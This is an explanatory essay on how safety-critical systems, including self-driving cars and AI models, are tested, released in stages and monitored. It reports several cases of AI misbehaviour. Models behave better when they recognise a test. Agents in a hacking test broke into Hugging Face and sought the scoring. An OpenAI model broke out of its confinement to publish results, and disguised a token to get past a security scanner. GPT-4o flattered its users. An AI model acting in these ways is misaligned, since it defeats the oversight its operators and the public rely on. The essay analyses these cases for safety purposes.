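| Experimental aircraft (US) | The aircraft need not meet the full design standards | Generally no paying passengers, and no flights over densely populated areas without permission | When the maker seeks full certification from the FAA |
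| Private human spaceflight (US) | Until 1 January 2028, the FAA generally may not regulate the safety of the people on board | Written informed consent, and protection of people on the ground | The FAA can act earlier after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous event |
| Chemical laboratories (US) | The EPA's accident rule does not count chemicals used under qualified supervision towards its thresholds | Separate rules on the safety of laboratory workers | At pilot-plant scale, where the exemption ends |
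| AI research and testing before release (EU) | The AI Act does not apply | Other laws, such as data protection | When the developer releases the system or tests it in the real world |
| Real-world tests of high-risk AI (EU) | The developer can test before meeting all the duties for release | A plan approved by an authority, informed consent in most cases, reversible results, and a limit of six months that can be extended once | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
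| AI sandboxes, or supervised trials (EU) | No fines under the Act for developers who follow the agreed plan in good faith | Supervision by an authority, and liability for any damage | When the system leaves the sandbox |

The aircraft rules are the easiest to defend, because they relax the design standards while keeping most people out of danger. American spaceflight law accepts more risk to passengers because they have chosen it. But passengers may be unable to judge the danger, as on Titan. The FAA can step in after a serious accident, which protects only later passengers.

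The EPA distinguishes between laboratories and pilot plants, which is sensible because quantities start to grow at the pilot stage. OSHA's process-safety rule makes no such distinction. It applies according to the quantity of listed or flammable chemicals, so many pilot plants are too small to be covered. Neither approach addresses a danger like the one at T2.

The EU exempts most work inside a developer's own premises from the Act, but the Act applies once a test involves the public. The test then needs approval, although the developer can usually begin if the authority has not replied within 30 days. This is a weaker check than a true hold point, where the developer would have to wait for explicit approval.

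The Act also has a rule on reusing evidence, similar to the American one. A developer that leaves a sandbox receives a report on what it did there, and the bodies that later assess the system must take the report positively into account, to speed up their work "to a reasonable extent". They will need to check which version the report covers and who used the system, since both may have changed by release.

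## Why do tests of a learned AI system carry over less well?

A pilot plant's test report, like the report from an EU sandbox, covers only one version in one setting. But engineers understand how the plant works, so they can often calculate how the results apply to other versions and settings. They can calculate much less from tests of a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its designers wrote.

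### What a physical test relies on

Suppose the solvent company has tested its cooling system on a 500-kilogram batch. It can apply the result to untested batch sizes because it has a specification (the mixture must stay below its decomposition temperature) and a law of physics that relates heat to batch size. The plant's behaviour also mostly changes smoothly, so if the cooling works with river water at 10 °C and at 20 °C, it should work at 15 °C. The worst case is limited too, because a batch cannot release more energy than its ingredients contain.

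Plants don't always behave this smoothly. T2's mixture, for example, began a second reaction above a certain temperature. But chemists know that such thresholds exist and can look for them with a calorimeter.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of software that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. Nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like in every light and behind every branch, so developers collect labelled images to use instead of a detailed specification. A single high-definition frame consists of more than 6 million numbers. The developers know every calculation the software performs on those numbers, but they have no law for predicting which images it will get wrong.

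The software can also give erratic answers on images that are only slightly different from the tested ones. Since 2013 researchers have shown many times that a change too small for a person to notice can alter a network's answer. Engineers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer for a particular image, but Paterson and colleagues report that these methods cannot yet handle many of the networks that industry uses. A small change in input can make conventional software go from a right answer to a wrong one too, but a programmer can find the line of code responsible.

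At worst, the detector misses every sign, and the rest of the car determines how much harm follows. Engineers can therefore limit that harm with a system outside the detector, such as a conventional emergency brake. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) allows less demanding requirements for a learned component that has such a backup.

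### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations a system was trained or tested on and the mix it encounters in use. Suppose an automated car fails on one in 10,000 trips that include a flooded street, and on one in 10 million other trips. The company runs its pilot in a dry city and then expands to wetter ones.

| Per 10 million trips | Pilot | Full service |
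|---|---|---|
| Share of trips with flooding | 0.1% | 1% |
| Trips with flooding | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected failures on those trips | 1 | 10 |
| Expected failures on other trips | 1 | 1 |
| Expected failures in total | 2 | 11 |

The car fails five and a half times as often, although nobody has changed it. If the company knew the failure probability in each situation, it could predict the new failure rate by multiplying each probability by the situation's new share of trips and adding the results. But a pilot of a million trips would include only about 1,000 with flooding, and there would be a 90 per cent chance that the car failed on none of them.

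Physical systems also encounter new conditions, as the Boeing 787's batteries did, but with a learned system it is harder to guess which conditions matter. Engineers would probably think to test driving software on flooded roads. The software might also fail when low sun falls on wet tarmac beside a faded sign, a combination they are unlikely to think of testing.

Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, cite a study in which software classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians when the images resembled its training data, but its accuracy fell significantly on other images. The mix of patients can also change while the disease stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues mention software that predicts which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. Its predictions are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria,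 which vary with demand and capacity, so a test in a quiet month may be a poor guide to the software's performance in a busy one.

### AMLAS, step by step

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, to produce a safety case for a single learned component. Its six stages run alongside development, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. Paterson and colleagues apply all six stages to the stop-sign detector.

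In the first stage, safety engineers work out what the detector must do for the car to be safe. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver, and allow for the number of signs on the road and the car's braking distance. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, locate it to within 1.2 metres, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.

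These figures make sense only in combination with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met the last requirement could report about 18 nonexistent signs a minute, so the car must not brake in response to a single frame. A branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so ten frames do not give the detector ten independent chances to see the sign.

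The second stage turns these requirements into a score that developers can compute, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The detector must score at least 0.90 out of 1 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage. These six conditions have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, though some may never occur. A hundred images of each combination would come to more than 170,000 for one type of sign, and a seventh condition with four levels would quadruple that number.

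In the third stage, the developers check whether the data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced between types of sign. The car in the example will drive in Britain, but the images come from Germany, so the developers remove the signs that Britain doesn't use. That may not be enough, because Germans drive on the right and most of their signs stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones. The developers also have too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones, which are useful only if they resemble real rain.

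The fourth stage is training, which involves chance, so each attempt produces a different network. The developers choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. In the fifth stage, they test the chosen network on images not used in its development, adding difficult cases such as partly hidden signs in fog. In the last stage, engineers install the network on the car's computer, which may store its numbers less precisely, and repeat the tests there. They repeat this stage with every update.

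Monitoring continues after launch. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose clinical use revealed hazards that its designers had not identified. For example, it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The method's best feature is that a reviewer can trace each test back to a hazard. But Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that setting precise scores and justifying the choice of data are still open problems. The projects they cite show that people can apply the method, but not that it prevents accidents. They designed it mainly for systems that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models.

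### The specification for road vehicles

For carmakers, *Road vehicles* (2024) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which engineers call ISO/PAS 8800, extends two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as a camera facing low sun.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the specification's order of work, which resembles that of AMLAS. Developers first construct a safety argument and define the AI system's requirements, then manage the data, build the model and test it. The specification also has clauses on collecting data from cars on the road, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and re-approving a system after retraining.

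The specification contains principles more than pass/fail criteria, because ISO thinks the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out a larger gap. The specification assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI component. There is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over, and the stop-sign figures suggest that this step may be the hardest part of the work.

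The specification works better for simpler systems. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) considers it sufficient, together with ISO 26262, for software that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds it incomplete for language models in vehicles, where a slow answer could delay steering. By February 2026, ISO had marked the specification for revision.

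### Operating limits tied to a place

The operator of an automated car often limits it to mapped streets in one city. This is practical because a car can check its position much more reliably than it can judge whether a scene resembles its training data. The boundary also determines which local signs, climate and driving habits the car encounters, but these can change. Paterson and colleagues say that researchers are still working on how to show that a description of operating conditions is complete.

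Moving an AI system to another place can require something close to a new pilot. In one York project, researchers adapted an AI system piloted in Copenhagen for use by the Welsh Ambulance Service. They observed and interviewed people to learn how the service worked before recommending how to use the system. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects and found that only this one had applied a method for understanding the wider working environment. A team that measured only the software's accuracy would not learn whether a busy call handler had time to read its advice.

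### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually have no such boundary. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its main argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. The developer agrees with experts on a list of dangerous abilities and then tests the model for each one.

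The sketch includes a margin for improvement after the tests. The margin covers a year of progress in how people prompt the model and in the software they connect to it, plus additional training equal to about a tenth of the original computation. Once improvements use up this margin, the developer must write a new safety case. If a model does have dangerous abilities, the developer would need to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use those abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

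In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept the aim but argue that this kind of work leaves out much of what makes a safety case useful. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and flight tests are only one check on those decisions. Developers of frontier models tend to train the model first and then argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing dangerous enough.

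Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training. The developer would keep a log of hazards, record what it did about each one, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. They also question definitions that count only harms such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, because the same flaw in a model's goals could also cause smaller harms. If developers cite the record of safety cases in other industries to justify their own, they should use the methods those industries used.

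Other critics had already attacked safety cases on other grounds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues respond that developers building a proper safety case gather evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. Buhl and colleagues had partly allowed for this, since they mention cases that begin before development and suggest that one could inform the decision to start training.

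The comparison with aircraft is only partly fair, because an aircraft engineer can usually calculate what a thicker wing spar will do, while a developer that removes dangerous chemistry from the training data has to rely on tests to find out how much less the model knows. Still, a record of such decisions takes little effort to keep and gives a reviewer something to examine besides test scores.

The critique is less convincing on the largest risks. It notes that if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. It then turns to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no cost is excessive compared with an infinite harm, so the developer cannot use the principle to decide when it may release the model.

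*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the two approaches. One part of the argument covers the general model's abilities and safeguards, and another covers the specific system that uses it, such as a hospital tool. This seems sensible because a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon can still recommend the wrong drug dose.

### Retraining and agreed changes

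If a chemical plant replaces a pump, its earlier tests of the relief valve usually remain valid. But retraining can alter any of a neural network's internal numbers, so extra training on snow may change how it performs in fog. Suppose the old stop-sign detector missed 10 of 1,000 test images and the new one misses 8. If those 8 were among the original 10, the new version is better on this evidence. If they are 8 different images, all of them foggy, retraining has fixed the old misses but introduced a weakness in fog, even though the score improved. As in the Bayesian calculations for updated cars, the old results count only as far as the developer can show that the new version is no worse.

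Requiring a full new approval for every update could leave people using a version with known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise for medical devices, the "predetermined change control plan", which Congress put into law in 2022. When a manufacturer applies for approval, it can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test each new version, what results it will require, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

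A plan for software that looks for skin cancer in photographs might allow retraining for a new camera, provided that the new version finds at least as many cancers in a set of test images as the old one. The FDA has in effect agreed to a hold point in advance and left the manufacturer to apply it. Reusing the test images is risky, because if the manufacturer tries 20 versions on the same set and keeps the best, that version may have scored highest by luck.

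Such plans work when the purpose stays the same and experts can determine the right answers. They would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list in advance the abilities that more training will produce.

### Uses and abilities nobody tested

A language model may help a student with an essay and a nurse with a calculation, tasks its developer may not have tested it on. A company that builds a product on the model can test it for its own purpose, but may not control when the developer changes the model.

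People also discover abilities in a model after its release. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems for a version of GPT-3 that was already available. The model's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. A tester who had not thought of adding those words would have greatly underestimated the model. Limiting early access, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, gives people time to find such abilities while few people can use the model.

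Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed that behaviour, but a language model can learn from its training what tests look like.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from covertly acting against their instructions. According to Feakins and colleagues, the training reduced this behaviour from over 10 per cent of cases to under 1 per cent. But the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert behaviour less likely. In one experimental run, such mentions rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of cases. Some of the improvement might therefore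 not carry over to real use.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of real tasks but in only 1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 4.2 per cent, close to the real rate. If a later version recognises nine-tenths of them, the measured rate falls to 1.4 per cent. The evaluators may conclude that the model has become safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. Counting how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning does not fully solve this problem, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

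### Tests that caused harm

Testing can also be dangerous. From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same month. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

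On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, which dated back to April.

A test of a capable model therefore needs its own safety case. The developer might claim that nothing the model does can reach an outside computer. Before running the model, it could check this claim with human testers and simple programs, as a reactor crew tests the pumps before loading fuel. It should also limit the number of agents and give someone outside the test team the power to stop the test. That person would need to be able to monitor the agents in real time. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

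Stricter isolation can leave a test without realistic websites and tools. The test then reveals less about how the model will behave in use, and the model may more easily detect that it is being tested. Developers can build replicas of outside systems, but good replicas take time and money.

### The advantages of testing software

In one respect, learned systems are much easier to test than a chemical plant, because developers can repeat a test millions of times. To show by the rule of three that the automated car fails on fewer than one flooded trip in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 flooded trips without a failure. The pilot would need 30 million trips to include that many, but a simulator can produce them directly. At the true rate of one in 10,000, 300,000 simulated floods would produce about 30 failures, and engineers could study each one. A chemical company might have to burst 30 reactors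 to get the same information.

Developers can also copy software exactly, whereas every carbon-fibre hull has its own flaws. They can replay a failure with a corrected version, as Volvo did in simulation after the Uber crash in Tempe, whereas nobody could rerun T2's last batch.

However, identical copies share their faults, and a simulator can test only the situations that someone has put into it. If simulated water reflects light differently from real water, even 300,000 runs would reveal little about flooded streets. The company could check for this by driving through real water on a closed track a few hundred times and comparing what the software detects with the simulator's predictions.

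## How are AI systems released in steps, and what does monitoring catch?

Simulators don't cover everything, so developers also have to learn from real use. In a staged release, they make a system available to successively larger groups, with a decision between steps on whether to continue. Companies release both robotaxis (automated cars that carry paying passengers) and language models this way. Public authorities make some of the decisions about robotaxis, while language model developers make nearly all of their own.

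### From a safety driver to more cities

According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its self-driving cars first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to the DMV for a permit to deploy them. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing stage. That is far too few to measure how often the cars kill people, but it should reveal faults that turn up every few thousand miles.

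The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires a company to describe its safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. The company must report the past year's collisions, hard braking and cars that became stuck on the road, and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operating limits. To change those limits, it must update the safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the conditions in which it wants to operate.

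A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, oversees the passenger service. In January 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, asked the commission to approve a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission approved both in August, after the DMV had done so (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

Within these limits, Waymo takes smaller steps. In a new city it usually starts with safety drivers, then lets employees ride in driverless cars, and then offers rides to the public in part of the city. It received California's first permit for driverless testing in 2018, as Andrew Hawkins reported in *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California* (2018). By late 2025, according to CBS News, it was offering driverless rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. A California State Assembly document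 describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, and counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one.

The new rules also allow the DMV to limit how many vehicles a company operates, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Such a restriction, like the European limit on the first Boeing 777s, is less disruptive than a full suspension.

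### From staff to the general public

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for updating a model in ChatGPT. Automated tests measure the new version's abilities, and experienced staff talk to it in what they call "vibe checks". Safety tests can block the launch. If the results are good, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Then it releases the update to everyone. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers who try to make the model misbehave.

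OpenAI has since described two more steps for such models: limited, monitored use by its own staff, and early access for selected organisations. OpenAI decides when to move to the next step, and no American agency has to approve the model first.

### How soon does a harm come to light?

Suppose a model causes a particular harm in one conversation in 10 million, and the first group of users has 10 million conversations a day. If p is the probability of harm in each conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one case in n conversations is

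P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

The chance is 63 per cent after one day, when pn is 1. It reaches 95 per cent after three days, when pn is 3, the same value the rule of three uses for 95 per cent confidence.

But the company may not learn of every case. If someone recognises only one case in ten, recognised cases occur once in 100 million conversations, and it takes thirty days to reach a 95 per cent chance of at least one recognised case. The model will have caused about 30 harms by then.

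The same calculation works for a group of any size. If the group has N conversations a day and someone recognises a fraction f of the cases, then

days until a 95% chance of a recognised case = 3/(N × p × f)

expected harms in that time = N × p × 3/(N × p × f) = 3/f

N cancels out of the second line, so a smaller first group doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before a case is likely to be recognised. It only spreads those harms over a longer time. The benefit of a small group is that fewer people are harmed while the company investigates and decides what to do. The table assumes that someone recognises one case in ten.

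| Conversations a day | Time until a 95% chance of a recognised case | Expected harms by then | Further harms if the company takes 30 days to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 8 years | 30 | 0.3 |
| 10 million | 30 days | 30 | 30 |
| 1 billion | About 7 hours | 30 | 3,000 |

A company that releases a model to only the smallest group for a week has less than a 1 per cent chance of a recognised case, so it learns almost nothing about this harm from a week without one. If it then opens the model to everyone, it gets its first real evidence only after everyone has access.

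Software that screens conversations can help a company recognise more cases, but when a harm is this rare, most of the alarms will be false. If the software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, compared with an average of one real case. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 100 people a full working day. A company that checks a random tenth of the alarms will miss about nine real cases in ten.

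### Plant instruments and safety performance indicators

Monitoring is easier in a chemical plant. The solvent company knows that temperature matters and has measured the temperature at which its mixture begins to decompose. It can check a thermometer against a known temperature, fit three in case one fails, and connect them to a switch that stops the feed before the mixture gets too hot.

Plant instruments can still mislead people. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control room light showed only that a relief valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not realise it was stuck open. An instrument also helps little if nobody knows the safe limit, as with Titan's strain gauges.

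ANSI/UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators because no single quantity shows whether an automated car is driving safely. Koopman and Wagner explain that these indicators are measurements from operation that relate directly to the safety case. Some count harm that has already happened, while others give earlier warning.

Suppose a company's safety case claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus no more than once in 100,000 encounters. The indicator is the number of illegal passes per 100,000 encounters, and the limit is one. Five illegal passes in 100,000 encounters would be strong evidence that the claim is false, even if no child was hurt, and the company would have to correct the cars or its argument.

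An indicator is unreliable if the records behind it are incomplete. If a car fails to recognise a school bus, its software may record neither the encounter nor the violation, so the company also needs reports from somebody else, such as the school district. Someone must also judge whether each recorded decision was right. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and their answer depends partly on how they model the other traffic.

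### Slow, diffuse and concealed harms

Staged release and monitoring work best for harms that appear quickly and are easy to attribute to the system. If a harm takes six months to appear, a two-month trial will miss it, and a company that updates its model every month will have released six more versions by the time it appears.

Diffuse harms are hard to detect even when they are common. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a mental-health crisis in any given month, and a new model raises that rate by 5 per cent. Among 100,000 early users, the company would expect 105 crises a month instead of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, it would need about 6.4 million users on the old version and as many on the new one. It would also need a way to find out who had a crisis. If 500 million people used the model, the same increase would mean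 25,000 more crises a month, but no individual case would look unusual.

Other harms stay hidden because of how people behave. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software will try to look like an ordinary programmer. A user who follows convincing but wrong advice may never discover the error, and so will not complain. The model may also conceal what it is doing, which is why developers want to read its reasoning as well as its answers.

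### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its California permits because of both a crash and what it told the regulator afterwards. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

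On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and made the car pull over, which is a sensible response to most minor collisions. The pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

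Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash the next day. The DMV said the video ended when the car first stopped, and that the agency had learned of the dragging from a different one. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm that investigated for the company later reported that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials about the dragging.

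On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect, saying its cars were "not safe for public operation", as Hawkins reported in *California DMV suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit ‘effective immediately’* (2023). It also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business.

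The monitoring equipment worked, since the car's cameras recorded what happened. But the regulator relied on the company to show and explain the recording, so it had no independent evidence when it most needed it.

### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for robotaxis comes from Waymo's crash record. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. It found that the cars had about 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers in the same cities. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury.

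Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote both studies, and the company supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check part of the evidence, because American companies must report such crashes to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Swiss Re supplied its own claims data on human drivers. The reductions are also large enough that moderate errors in the comparison would not reverse them.

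The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 on, according to the State Assembly document. At the 2013 death rate for American human drivers used earlier, that distance would result in about 0.7 deaths, too few for a useful comparison.

Kusano and colleagues' results also apply mainly to city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The cars had much less experience on freeways, and they had trouble there in 2026.

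### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and issued a formal recall in December.

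The update may not have worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator began examining the recall's effectiveness in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The update may still have had some effect, since the fleet was growing and more people were looking for violations, but an effective update should have left very few incidents to report. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told reporters it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

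Waymo also had trouble correcting its cars' behaviour around roadworks. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May. Waymo took its cars off freeways in June until it could update the software. The same kind of problem returned in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the company's filings, lists eight cars that drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where the cars could go, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November.

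The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways that month and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy and said that none of the incidents had caused a collision or injury.

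These 11 incidents in 40 days amount to about one per car every 16,000 days. A pilot of 100 such cars would have one roughly every five months, so a short pilot would probably miss a fault that a large fleet would reveal within days. Monitoring detected the fault before anyone was hurt, and the DMV could restrict freeway driving without stopping Waymo's service in the cities. But Waymo twice took action that did not solve the problem, so early detection protected the public only while the cars stayed off the freeway.

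A second recall on the same day followed a collision in May. A Waymo car had stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when they had gone, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once it lost sight of the officer. A test that checked only whether the car recognised hand signals would have missed this fault.

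In January a Waymo car also hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the city streets Waymo has studied, but it is weaker for freeways and for driving around school buses.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

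The update's results in OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of these results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it thought this change might have made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests measured such ratings too, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same kind of signal it had used in training.

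OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI noticed the fault within days because it was common and easy to recognise, and users were posting examples online. A model that encouraged one vulnerable person in a million to make a disastrous decision would not have produced such a clear signal.

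OpenAI has since promised to treat faults of this kind as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely. It also said it would test for sycophancy and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before its release. Giving the testers' judgment more weight is sensible, though it will delay some harmless updates.

### A model paused in internal use

A small first stage worked better for an OpenAI model built to run on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff began using the model under monitoring and found behaviour that earlier tests had missed. In one case, it was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit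 them to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to confine it, then published the results.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Releasing a training method did little harm, but if the model had published a password or a dangerous design, restricting the model's use to a few employees would not have limited the damage.

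In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the command ran. Its purpose was easy to establish because it had written in its reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

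Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work until a user has looked at it. It also wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks. When it then repeated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

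OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. Retesting known failures is a good check of a repair, but it gives less evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

### Limited access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave full access to these abilities to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for people who defend computer systems to follow. According to Fortune (2026), the first group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the companies.

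The more restricted version reached the public much faster. The Next Web (2026) reports that selected organisations received it first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. A few days can reveal crashes, obvious misbehaviour and some ways round the safeguards, but not slow harms, so Astra's safety at that point depended mostly on earlier tests and monitoring that continued after release.

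OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools for a customer. If the monitoring software detects a possible unauthorised action, it stops the task. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and let the task continue. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The Next Web reports that safety monitoring adds 20 per cent to computing costs, and that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's figures for the model when it was released.

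### Reading the model's reasoning

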